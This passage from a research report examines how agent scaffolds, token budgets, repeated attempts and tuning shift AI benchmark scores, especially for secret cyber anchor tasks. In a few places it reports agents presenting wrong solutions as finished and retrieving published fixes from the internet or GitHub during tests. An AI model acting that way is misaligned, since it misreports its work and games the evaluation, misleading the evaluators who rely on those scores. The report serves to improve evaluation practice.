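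The gap was larger still on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold, the Standard harness, and 99.9% in another, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

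The difference in reasoning effort can't explain the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra used maximum effort in the Standard harness and a lower setting in the Provider Adapter. It still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off. With reasoning off, the model should have little reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit may have come from keeping earlier moves and their results in context.

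Part of the gap between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, came from the scaffold. Many people compared the two scores directly, but TNW points out that Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is much better at these games either way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold increase in Sol's score to preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. This is a developer's claim about its own model, though ARC Prize's results for Astra support it.

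In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) raised a system's score by 52 percentage points by changing only the adapter. They ran the model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, on 350 real software problems. With a basic adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to add and remove, and the system solved 19.3% of the problems. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then generated the patch automatically, and the system solved 71.2%. Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% for this comparison, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

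With the basic adapter, the scoring software could not apply 69.1% of the patches because of mistakes such as wrong line numbers. About 62% of the patches it could apply solved the problem, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. Most of the gap between the adapters' scores therefore came from these mistakes, and counting the unusable patches would have revealed the cause immediately.

The ten-task scheme is vulnerable to this kind of fault. A developer's private tasks already work with its scaffold, but a third party's anchor tasks may need a new adapter. Any mistake in the adapter would make the anchors harder without affecting the private tasks, which is the anchor-only shift described earlier.

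Zheng and colleagues found smaller differences when every scaffold had a full adapter. They ran three models in seven scaffolds, three times each. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points for each of the other two. The GenericAgent scaffold came last with all three models. Excluding GenericAgent and a variant derived from it reduced the gaps to 10.3 points for Qwen and 4 to 6 points for the others.

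### Small differences

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. GLM-5.3's success rate varied by only 0.9 points between scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's varied by 7.5, from 84.1% to 91.6%. They then calculated how much of the variance in the results, each of which is a success or a failure, came from each source:

| Source | Share of variance |
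|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Everything else | 65.0% |

Shares of variance like this 0.29% are small even for effects that matter. If one scaffold solves 50% of tasks and another solves 60%, the choice of scaffold accounts for only 1% of the variance, because most of the variation is between easy and hard tasks or between lucky and unlucky attempts. In this study, the average success rates for the three scaffolds were 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2%. This close to 100%, the 3-point gap between the lowest and highest equals about 0.5 logits, although much of it comes from Inkling's poor results in one scaffold. Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap also equals nearly 0.6 logits, but it reflects a difference of only about 11 tasks.

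The 65% labelled "everything else" also matters for anchors, because it includes both luck and any tendency of a scaffold to help with some tasks and hinder others. The study counted one attempt per combination of task, model and scaffold, so these shares don't separate the two.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest difference between scaffolds was 8 points, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18. The scaffolds differed much more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

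The scaffolds also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. The models ended 14 out of 100 runs in OpenHands-SDK by presenting a wrong solution as finished, but never did so in Goose. Runs in OpenCode were more likely to time out. Giving every run more time would therefore probably help OpenCode most, and could change the ranking of the scaffolds.

Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They ran all seven on 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified and four of them on 447 easier ones. On the hard tasks, the average success rates of the three scaffolds differed by no more than 1.5 points, and each scaffold was best for some models. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

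OpenCode's results stood out with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, its solve rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than the other scaffolds'. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its solve rate on the hard tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's. Choosing OpenCode would therefore make Qwen look weaker and DeepSeek look stronger.

The deficit with Qwen probably came from the length limit on responses, though this is not proven. In 34 of OpenCode's 447 runs, the last response hit the limit, and all but one of those runs failed. Claude Code's responses hit its limit in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but this could be due to chance. In a separate test, adding Claude Code's instruction to continue made little difference.

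### Rerun noise as a baseline

Liu and Han also repeated many runs without changing anything. On the 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed the results of 13% of tasks between success and failure. Switching the scaffold also changed 13% of results, while switching the model changed 26%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, reruns changed 6–8% of results and switching the scaffold changed 7–8%.

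Many published comparisons lack this baseline, and a single run can mislead even on hundreds of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and by 3.4 in the second. The second result was statistically significant on its own, but no difference was significant over both runs. Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

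It would be a mistake, however, to conclude that the choice of scaffold has no more effect than a rerun. Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ in one scaffold and $q$ in another. Two independent attempts in the first scaffold have different results with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two in the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. One attempt in each has different results with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Subtracting the average of the two rerun probabilities leaves

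$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

A new scaffold thus increases the expected share of changed results by the square of the change in success probability, which is small unless the change in probability is large. If a scaffold raised the success probability of every task by 10 percentage points, it would add only 1 percentage point to the share of changed results, or about half a task out of 45. A shift of half a logit on tasks with a 50% success rate would add 1.5 points. Comparing changed results can therefore rule out a very large effect on a large share of the tasks, but not a shift of the size that mattered in the threshold examples.

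Average success rates are more sensitive to a shift in one direction, and Liu and Han calculate how often an evaluator would detect one. With 45 tasks and one run per scaffold, an evaluator would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a 5-point difference four times in five. If 13% of results change on a rerun, ten anchors would produce one or two changed results even with the same scaffold, so one changed anchor is no evidence that the scaffold matters.

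### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results differ less in logits than in their headline figures. The table shows the largest gap each study found between whole scaffolds running the same model. It omits ARC-AGI-3 because that benchmark's score is not a simple success rate.

| Study | Lowest and highest success rate | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | 56% and 84% | 1.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 38.5% and 62.8% | 1.0 |
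| Dan and colleagues | 84.1% and 91.6% | 0.7 |
| Liu and Han | 46% and 60% | 0.6 |
| Vats and Golev | 38% and 46% | 0.3 |

Picking the largest gap exaggerates the effect, especially in studies with many pairings, and typical gaps were much smaller. But even the studies known for small effects had at least one gap near or above half a logit, except Vats and Golev's, which had only six pairings.

The type of task explains part of the remaining difference. An agent fixing a software problem can reread the code if it forgets something and can do most of its work with a shell. In an unfamiliar game, a model that loses its earlier observations may have to rediscover the rules. Similarly, an agent in a long hacking task has to remember which attacks it has tried and what each revealed. GAIA questions require finding information on the web, so replacing a browser with a search tool can affect many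 of them.

Context management matters only when the context runs short. With Qwen3.8-27B, the history outgrew the context window in 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 hard runs. The other scaffolds avoided this by shortening the history, but at least one of them solved only 3 of those 11 tasks, so most of the runs that overflowed would probably have failed anyway. Liu and Han mention another study in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens.

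Adapters probably account for some of the large gaps. Liu and Han compared mature products and repaired faults that would have spoiled the comparison, such as a search program that OpenCode could not download without internet access. Dan and colleagues had to modify some of the test machines before they could install two of their scaffolds. Even then, 13 runs failed because the scaffold and the scoring software used incompatible versions of Node, a program for running JavaScript. Less careful researchers would have recorded more failures of this kind as differences between scaffolds.

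The results also depend on which models are tested. Zheng and colleagues and Dan and colleagues both found the largest gap with their weakest model, whereas on GAIA's harder questions Anthropic's strongest model gained the most. Adding a very weak model would also increase the share of variance due to models and reduce the share due to the scaffold, without changing any scaffold's effect.

Liu and Han's results suggest that a model has only a small advantage in the scaffold its developer built, which matters when two developers each use their own. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 95% of the easier tasks in Claude Code and 93% in each of the other two scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It did no better in Claude Code on the hard tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the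 other three. But these scaffolds are public products that any developer can use. A model trained on records of one scaffold's runs may depend on that scaffold far more. Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which such models lost up to 29 points when run in another scaffold.

### Why ten anchors can move when the average does not

The public Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for many models in two or three scaffolds on each of nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues used these results to estimate inter-scaffold reliability, which is roughly the correlation between the same models' results in two different scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scaffolds rank the models identically, while 0 would mean that the ranking in one scaffold does not help predict the ranking in the other.

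The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had so few scaffolds, but they do not overlap, so the scaffold's influence depends on the benchmark. A shortage of tasks does not by itself explain the low value, since Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard has only 45.

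For $n$ tasks, the formula is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{IM}^2/n + \sigma_{MA}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' general ability, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ measures how much particular models suit particular tasks, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ measures how much they suit particular scaffolds. $\sigma_e^2$ covers everything else, including luck, and equals about 3.3 on the logit scale. With invented values of 1, 1 and 0.2 for the first three, the reliability is 0.83 with 300 tasks and 0.68 with ten. With the same models and scaffolds, results would agree less well on ten anchors than on the full benchmark, because luck averages out less over ten tasks.

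The formula leaves out a scaffold's effects on particular tasks because they cancel when every model runs in the same scaffold. But A's and B's models run in different scaffolds, so the effects remain when the two are compared, and the results from Hardy and colleagues described earlier suggest that these effects are large.

Vats and Golev's results show how an overall average can hide such effects. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK had the same overall success rates, 50% with one model and 46% with the other. But on eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, the success rate across both models was 69% in OpenHands-SDK and 38% in OpenCode. OpenCode made up the difference on other kinds of task, such as fixing bugs. Each rate on the eight tasks comes from only 16 runs, and this was the most striking of eight categories, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gap. Taken at face value,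 the gap is 1.3 logits on this kind of task, compared with zero on average. Ten cyber anchors would be more like a single category than a broad benchmark, so changing the scaffold could shift their results even if it left a broad average unchanged.

Liu and Han looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably wins and found none. Across two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which one scaffold solved a task and the other failed it in each of two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. This is evidence against a strong pattern, but with only 12 cases, the true rate at which the same scaffold wins twice could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Both models were also tested only on software repair. The two studies are therefore compatible if task-specific effects are modest among mature coding scaffolds and larger on other benchmarks or with more specialised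 scaffolds.

### Adding and removing tools

Liu and Han also changed the tools inside a single scaffold. They ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hard tasks and removed either the file-editing tools or the shell:

| Tools available | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| All, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| No file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| No shell, one run | 34 |

The result without editing tools is not surprising, because Opus 5 could still change files through shell commands. With only the editing tools, it could not run the program or its tests, but it still solved almost as many tasks. It evidently did not need to test its changes to fix most of these problems. However, with 45 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several points.

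The result would not carry over to the web-server task. A model can repair a program by reading it carefully, but it can't break into a server without a way to send requests. Removing the shell would make that anchor task impossible unless another tool could replace it. The effect of removing a tool therefore depends on whether the remaining tools can do the same job, which is hard to judge from the number of tools.

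OpenCode's search tools fail when the search program they depend on is missing. In the first runs on the hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 percentage points lower without the program, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 2 points higher and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 4 points higher. These differences are all within the noise for 45 tasks, so they neither justify applying the same correction for a missing tool to every model nor show that its absence affects the models differently.

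Internet access had a much clearer effect, because many agents used it to find the published solution. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Together, the DeepSeek and Qwen models succeeded in 96% of the runs where they retrieved the fix and 71% of those where they never used the network. Some of that difference may be because fixes were easier to find for some tasks than for others. Dan and colleagues made a more direct comparison by blocking GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the block.

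An agent without internet access can still find a solution that was left on the test machine by accident. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their machines still held later versions of the code, including the official fixes. After they removed these versions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8 points, but Qwen 3.6-flash's fell by only 2.

Secret anchors have no published solution, so web access should help with them less than with tasks based on public software problems. If a developer's private suite contains many tasks based on such problems, web access will make its private tasks look too easy, just as a scaffold tuned to them does. Someone would have to search the run logs for retrieved solutions, as Liu and Han did, to find out how much help the model had received, since this can't be learned from a list of permitted tools.

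## Experiments that change elicitation effort

Two developers could use the same scaffold and still get different results from the same model if one allows more tokens, more attempts or more weeks of preparation. An experiment that varies one of these kinds of effort has to hold the others constant.

| Kind of effort | What the experimenter varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Tokens, money or time per attempt | Model, prompt, scaffold, number of attempts |
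| Attempts | Number of fresh runs at each task | Model, prompt, scaffold, budget per run |
| Tuning | Prompt, tools and scaffold settings | Model, budget, number of attempts |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Prompt, scaffold, budget, number of attempts |

Budgets and attempts are easy to count from the run logs. The work that goes into tuning and fine-tuning has no comparable unit, because a skilled engineer may achieve more in a week than someone else does in a month.

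### Larger token budgets

Evaluators can use the same run to measure success at several token budgets. They let the model work up to a high limit and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. A success after 12 million tokens then counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 50 million. This assumes the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit.

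The two models in the joint testing exercise reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, but newer models keep improving well beyond that budget. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published results from their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

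*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the budget for six models on five other benchmarks, using one simple scaffold throughout. The table shows the average gain from the highest budget evaluators typically use to the highest in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
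| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their typical budgets were already large. That does not explain HealthBench, where raising the budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

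A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model could complete a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. If A's limit is 2.5 million tokens and B's is 50 million, no model can complete an anchor at A that needs 10 million. And if the anchors are longer than A's private tasks, A's limit lowers the anchor results more than the private ones, which makes the private tasks look too easy.

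Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget, so the choice of budget affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI estimates how long a cyber task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, this rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite as of May 2026 was 12 hours.

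### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt. It fails one attempt with probability $1-p$ and, if the attempts are independent, fails all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a task on 10% of single attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$.

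| Success rate with one attempt | At least one success in three | At least one success in ten | Gain from one to ten, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 88% | 99.9% | 6.9 |

These gains are several times larger than most scaffold effects in the previous section. They also grow with the starting success rate, so no single correction in logits would suit every anchor.

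The increase comes from the scoring rule, not from running the task ten times. Reporting the average success rate over ten attempts makes the estimate of $p$ more precise but does not shift its expected value. If A reports averages and B counts any success as a pass, their results are not comparable, even if both ran every anchor ten times.

### Why real attempts fall short of the formula

The formula applies to one task with a known success rate. People often insert the average rate for a whole benchmark, which overstates the benefit of repetition. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average rate is 10%, for which the formula gives 65% of tasks solved after ten attempts, but the model solves only 45%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that using the average rate gives an upper bound, and *Compute-Bounded Security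 Assurance* (2026) points out that this holds even when the attempts at each task are independent.

Success rates differ a great deal between tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Claude Opus passed six tasks every time and never passed eight others. Two attempts at the same task both succeeded about 33% of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, this 33% would imply a success rate of 57% per attempt, and Opus would have passed about 1% of tasks all eight times, instead of the 24% it did pass.

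The formula also overestimates the gain from repeated attempts in *CUA-SWE* (2026). An agent solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks (38%) on its first attempt and 62% after three attempts, while the formula predicts 76%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six of 48 maths problems, and four of those problems were solved in both runs. If every problem had been equally likely to be solved, the expected overlap would have been about one.

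Repeated attempts at one task can be close to independent if each starts afresh. Bay and Yearick analysed records of a small model that had answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five sessions, and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions. Agent runs can be dependent in more ways. For example, a faulty adapter can ruin every attempt, and a file left behind by one attempt can help the next.

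This uncertainty matters in the ten-task comparison. Suppose A's model had one attempt at each anchor and solved three, while B's had ten attempts, with any success counting, and solved six. If A's model has a 30% chance on every anchor, it would solve between nine and ten on average with ten attempts. If it can solve only the same three each time, it would still solve three. B's score of six is between these two results, so the extra attempts could explain B's whole lead or none of it.

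### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared ways of using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs solved 61% of the questions at least once, compared with 42% for one long run. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short runs solved 70% and one long run solved 67%, and ten runs overtook one only when the total was between 23 and 30 million tokens. A software agent needs many steps to make progress, so a tenth of the tokens may not be enough to finish a task.

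When the scoring software showed the models whether each submission was right and let them continue, their success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25 percentage points after the first submission, compared with 9 points without feedback. The formula for independent attempts doesn't apply here, because the submissions belong to one run and the model can see its earlier answers.

Counting any success as a pass makes sense only if someone can recognise the success. In Bay and Yearick's example, the small model produced at least one correct answer for 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 45%. The second figure is much more useful to someone who can't check the answers. In the web-server task, the attacker can see whether the exploit worked, so a score based on ten attempts describes a real threat.

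### The Erdős problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

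Epoch also made additional attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, for less than $300, while every solution to the other three cost more. Repeating the $300 run would therefore probably have produced the same two solutions. The other three seem to have needed the larger budgets, and a single attempt at problem 548 or 571 might well have failed. The setup also varied, so we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

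More effort did not help with most of the problems. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining 63 problems, and none produced a solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that Astra's score remains 2 of 68, because only the benchmark run gave every model the same conditions.

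A pricing mistake nearly invalidated even that comparison. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software charged its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and disallowed a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. The same run therefore scores 2 at $300 and 3 at about $550. The correction is imperfect because Astra could check its remaining budget, which showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300. It might have paced its work differently with the correct figure.

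AI can solve more than five of these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

### Tuning and fine-tuning

Measurements of tuning are less systematic than those of budgets and attempts. Changes to the agent's prompt made no significant difference in the joint testing exercise, whereas OpenAI reports that two context settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. It also warns that current methods are inconsistent and often transfer poorly to other models and tasks.

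Tuning can also make a model seem better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same ten tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. With the best prompt, the model will solve about eight of the ten by luck, but on ten new tasks it will solve about five. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, lists both such overfitting and underestimating a model as risks of elicitation. It advises evaluators to record each change and its effect on the results.

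METR (2024) included elicitation guidelines in an example protocol for testing autonomous agents. The protocol has to allow for an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model achieved in the test and what it could achieve with better preparation. One way to estimate this gap is to look for spurious failures, such as those caused by a broken tool, and discount them. METR cautions that evaluators will overestimate the model if they count genuine failures as spurious.

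Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt can, but the result depends heavily on the training data. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that some data closed a substantial part of the gap between weaker and stronger models on hazardous tasks, while other data helped little or made performance worse. No one seems to have published a curve of success on cyber tasks against the amount of fine-tuning, as AISI has for tokens.

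### Carry-over from private tasks to secret anchors

A developer tunes its system by making a change, running its private tasks and keeping the change if the score improves. It can't do this with a secret anchor, because it has no anchor score until the real run. Tuning therefore helps on the anchors only as far as it carries over from other tasks.

Some of that effort should carry over almost completely to the anchor tasks. A larger token budget or better recovery from errors, for example, helps with most long tasks. But a prompt with advice about web servers helps with a web-server anchor and may be useless or distracting on a decryption anchor. Fine-tuning on solutions to the private tasks could teach the model a general skill or only habits that work on those tasks.

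Suppose months of tuning raise B's performance on its private tasks by 1 logit. If the whole gain carries over to the anchors, the estimated difficulty of the private tasks stays correct. If half carries over, the private tasks look 0.5 logits easier than they are, and if none does, they look 1 logit easier. Nobody can tell from the anchor results which of these happened without knowing how B's model would have done on the anchors before the tuning.

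Low carry-over can still be informative. The anchor result is a better guide than the private one to how B's system would handle an unfamiliar real target, because the developer has not tuned for that target either. But an attacker who spent weeks on one target could adapt the system to it, and secret anchors would underestimate what that attacker could achieve.

Secrecy also rules out ordinary debugging. If an anchor fails because of an incompatible adapter, B has to repair the fault after seeing the failure, and can easily go from repairing a tool to improving a prompt until the anchor succeeds. After several such changes and reruns, the anchor is no longer untuned, even if it has never left B's machines.

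### Equal effort and maximum effort

The NAAIMES guidance recommends using the same scoring criteria for every model but choosing prompts and settings based on the aim. Using the same prompts and settings for every model makes runs easier to compare, but finding out what a model can do requires prompts and settings that suit it.

Giving models equal effort requires choosing a unit, such as dollars or tokens. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so an equal budget in dollars gives Astra about half as many tokens. An equal token budget would favour a model that needs fewer tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its trend in cyber capabilities so that results stay comparable, although AISI acknowledges that the limit lowers success rates. The trend can show which model does more with 2.5 million tokens, but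 an attacker could use more tokens than that.

Elicitation effort has no natural maximum, because another prompt or another month of fine-tuning might always help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the effort of a motivated bad actor and says that going further is probably too conservative, but it calls the right amount of effort an open question. Irregular's measure of cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, offers a partial guide. It falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. But a budget larger than the one with the lowest cost per success may reveal more dangerous capabilities, and a government or a large criminal group could afford it.

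An evaluator can both compare systems at equal token budgets and estimate what each can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. If developer B ran the anchors with 50 million tokens and developer A with 2.5 million, an analyst can compare A's successes with those B had reached by 2.5 million, and still use B's full result to estimate what its system can do. The same method works for attempts if both developers record every outcome. It doesn't work for tuning or fine-tuning, because an analyst can't tell from the logs how a model would have done with fewer weeks of preparation. An equal comparison would require running the anchors again with an untuned version of the system.

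For a safety threshold, maximum effort is the better aim, since a model that passes as safe only because its developer stopped early may prove dangerous when someone else tries harder. A low score therefore needs evidence of how much effort went into getting it. A model that solves three of the ten anchors with 2.5 million tokens and one attempt gives much less evidence of its limits than one that solves three with 50 million tokens and ten attempts.

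## Published results for the same tasks run by different bodies

In the experiments on scaffolds and effort, one team usually ran every condition, so it could hold the budget constant, repair a broken adapter and run every scaffold on the same machines. Two developers running the same anchor tasks would have no shared team to do this. They would be more like organisations that run the same public benchmark separately, each with its own scaffold, budget, machines and scoring software.

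The scores that different organisations publish for the same tasks show how much results can differ in practice, but rarely why. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into six parts, from what the model observes to how its work is checked. Two organisations can differ in all six, as well as in budget and scoring, and a single gap between their scores can't show how much each of these eight possible causes contributed.

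Public benchmarks are also an imperfect substitute for secret anchors, because developers can tune their systems on public tasks. The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores may therefore be larger on public tasks than on secret ones.

### Five scores for Claude Opus 4.5

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public software problems. Its creator, Scale AI, runs many models on it in a standard scaffold, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, compare this with 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points, or about 0.38 logits. They use pairs like this one to argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. Six leading models in Scale's scaffold scored within 4.9 points of one another, about half the gap between the two Opus scores.

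But the 55.4% is poorly documented. Zhang and colleagues took it from Morph, a company that sells software for coding agents, and Quesma (2026) lists it as self-reported. Augment Code's own run of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 49.8%, which would shrink the scaffold gap to 3.9 points, less than the spread between the six models. Augment Code sells a competing agent, which came first in its comparison with 51.8%, so it had no reason to want a high score for Claude Code. Another weakness of the argument is that it compares models from the top of a ranking, whose scores are bound to be close together, with a scaffold gap that stood out for its size.

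The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit separate from the government's CAISI, has also run the benchmark. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, compared with Anthropic's own score of 51.6%. The table adds two newer models that Scale, CAIS and the developers all tested.

| Model | Task set | Operator | Scaffold | Budget per task | Attempts | Score |
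|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Scale Labs | SWE-Agent | 250 turns | 1 | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Augment Code | Claude Code | not stated | not stated | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | CAIS | Terminus-2 | 100 minutes | not stated | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic | not stated | not stated | not stated | 51.6% |
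| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | unclear | Claude Code | not stated | not stated | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 250 turns | 1 | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | CAIS | Terminus-2 | 100 minutes | not stated | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Pro | Anthropic | not stated | not stated | not stated | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | Scale Labs | mini-swe-agent | 250 turns | 1 | 59.1% |
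| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | CAIS | Terminus-2 | 100 minutes | not stated | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | not stated | not stated | not stated | 57.7% |

Chance explains little of the wider gaps. Scale reports a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points for Opus 4.5, but much of that comes from the choice of problems, which was the same for everyone. If 13% of results changed on a rerun, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the scores from two runs of 731 problems would typically differ by about 1.3 points.

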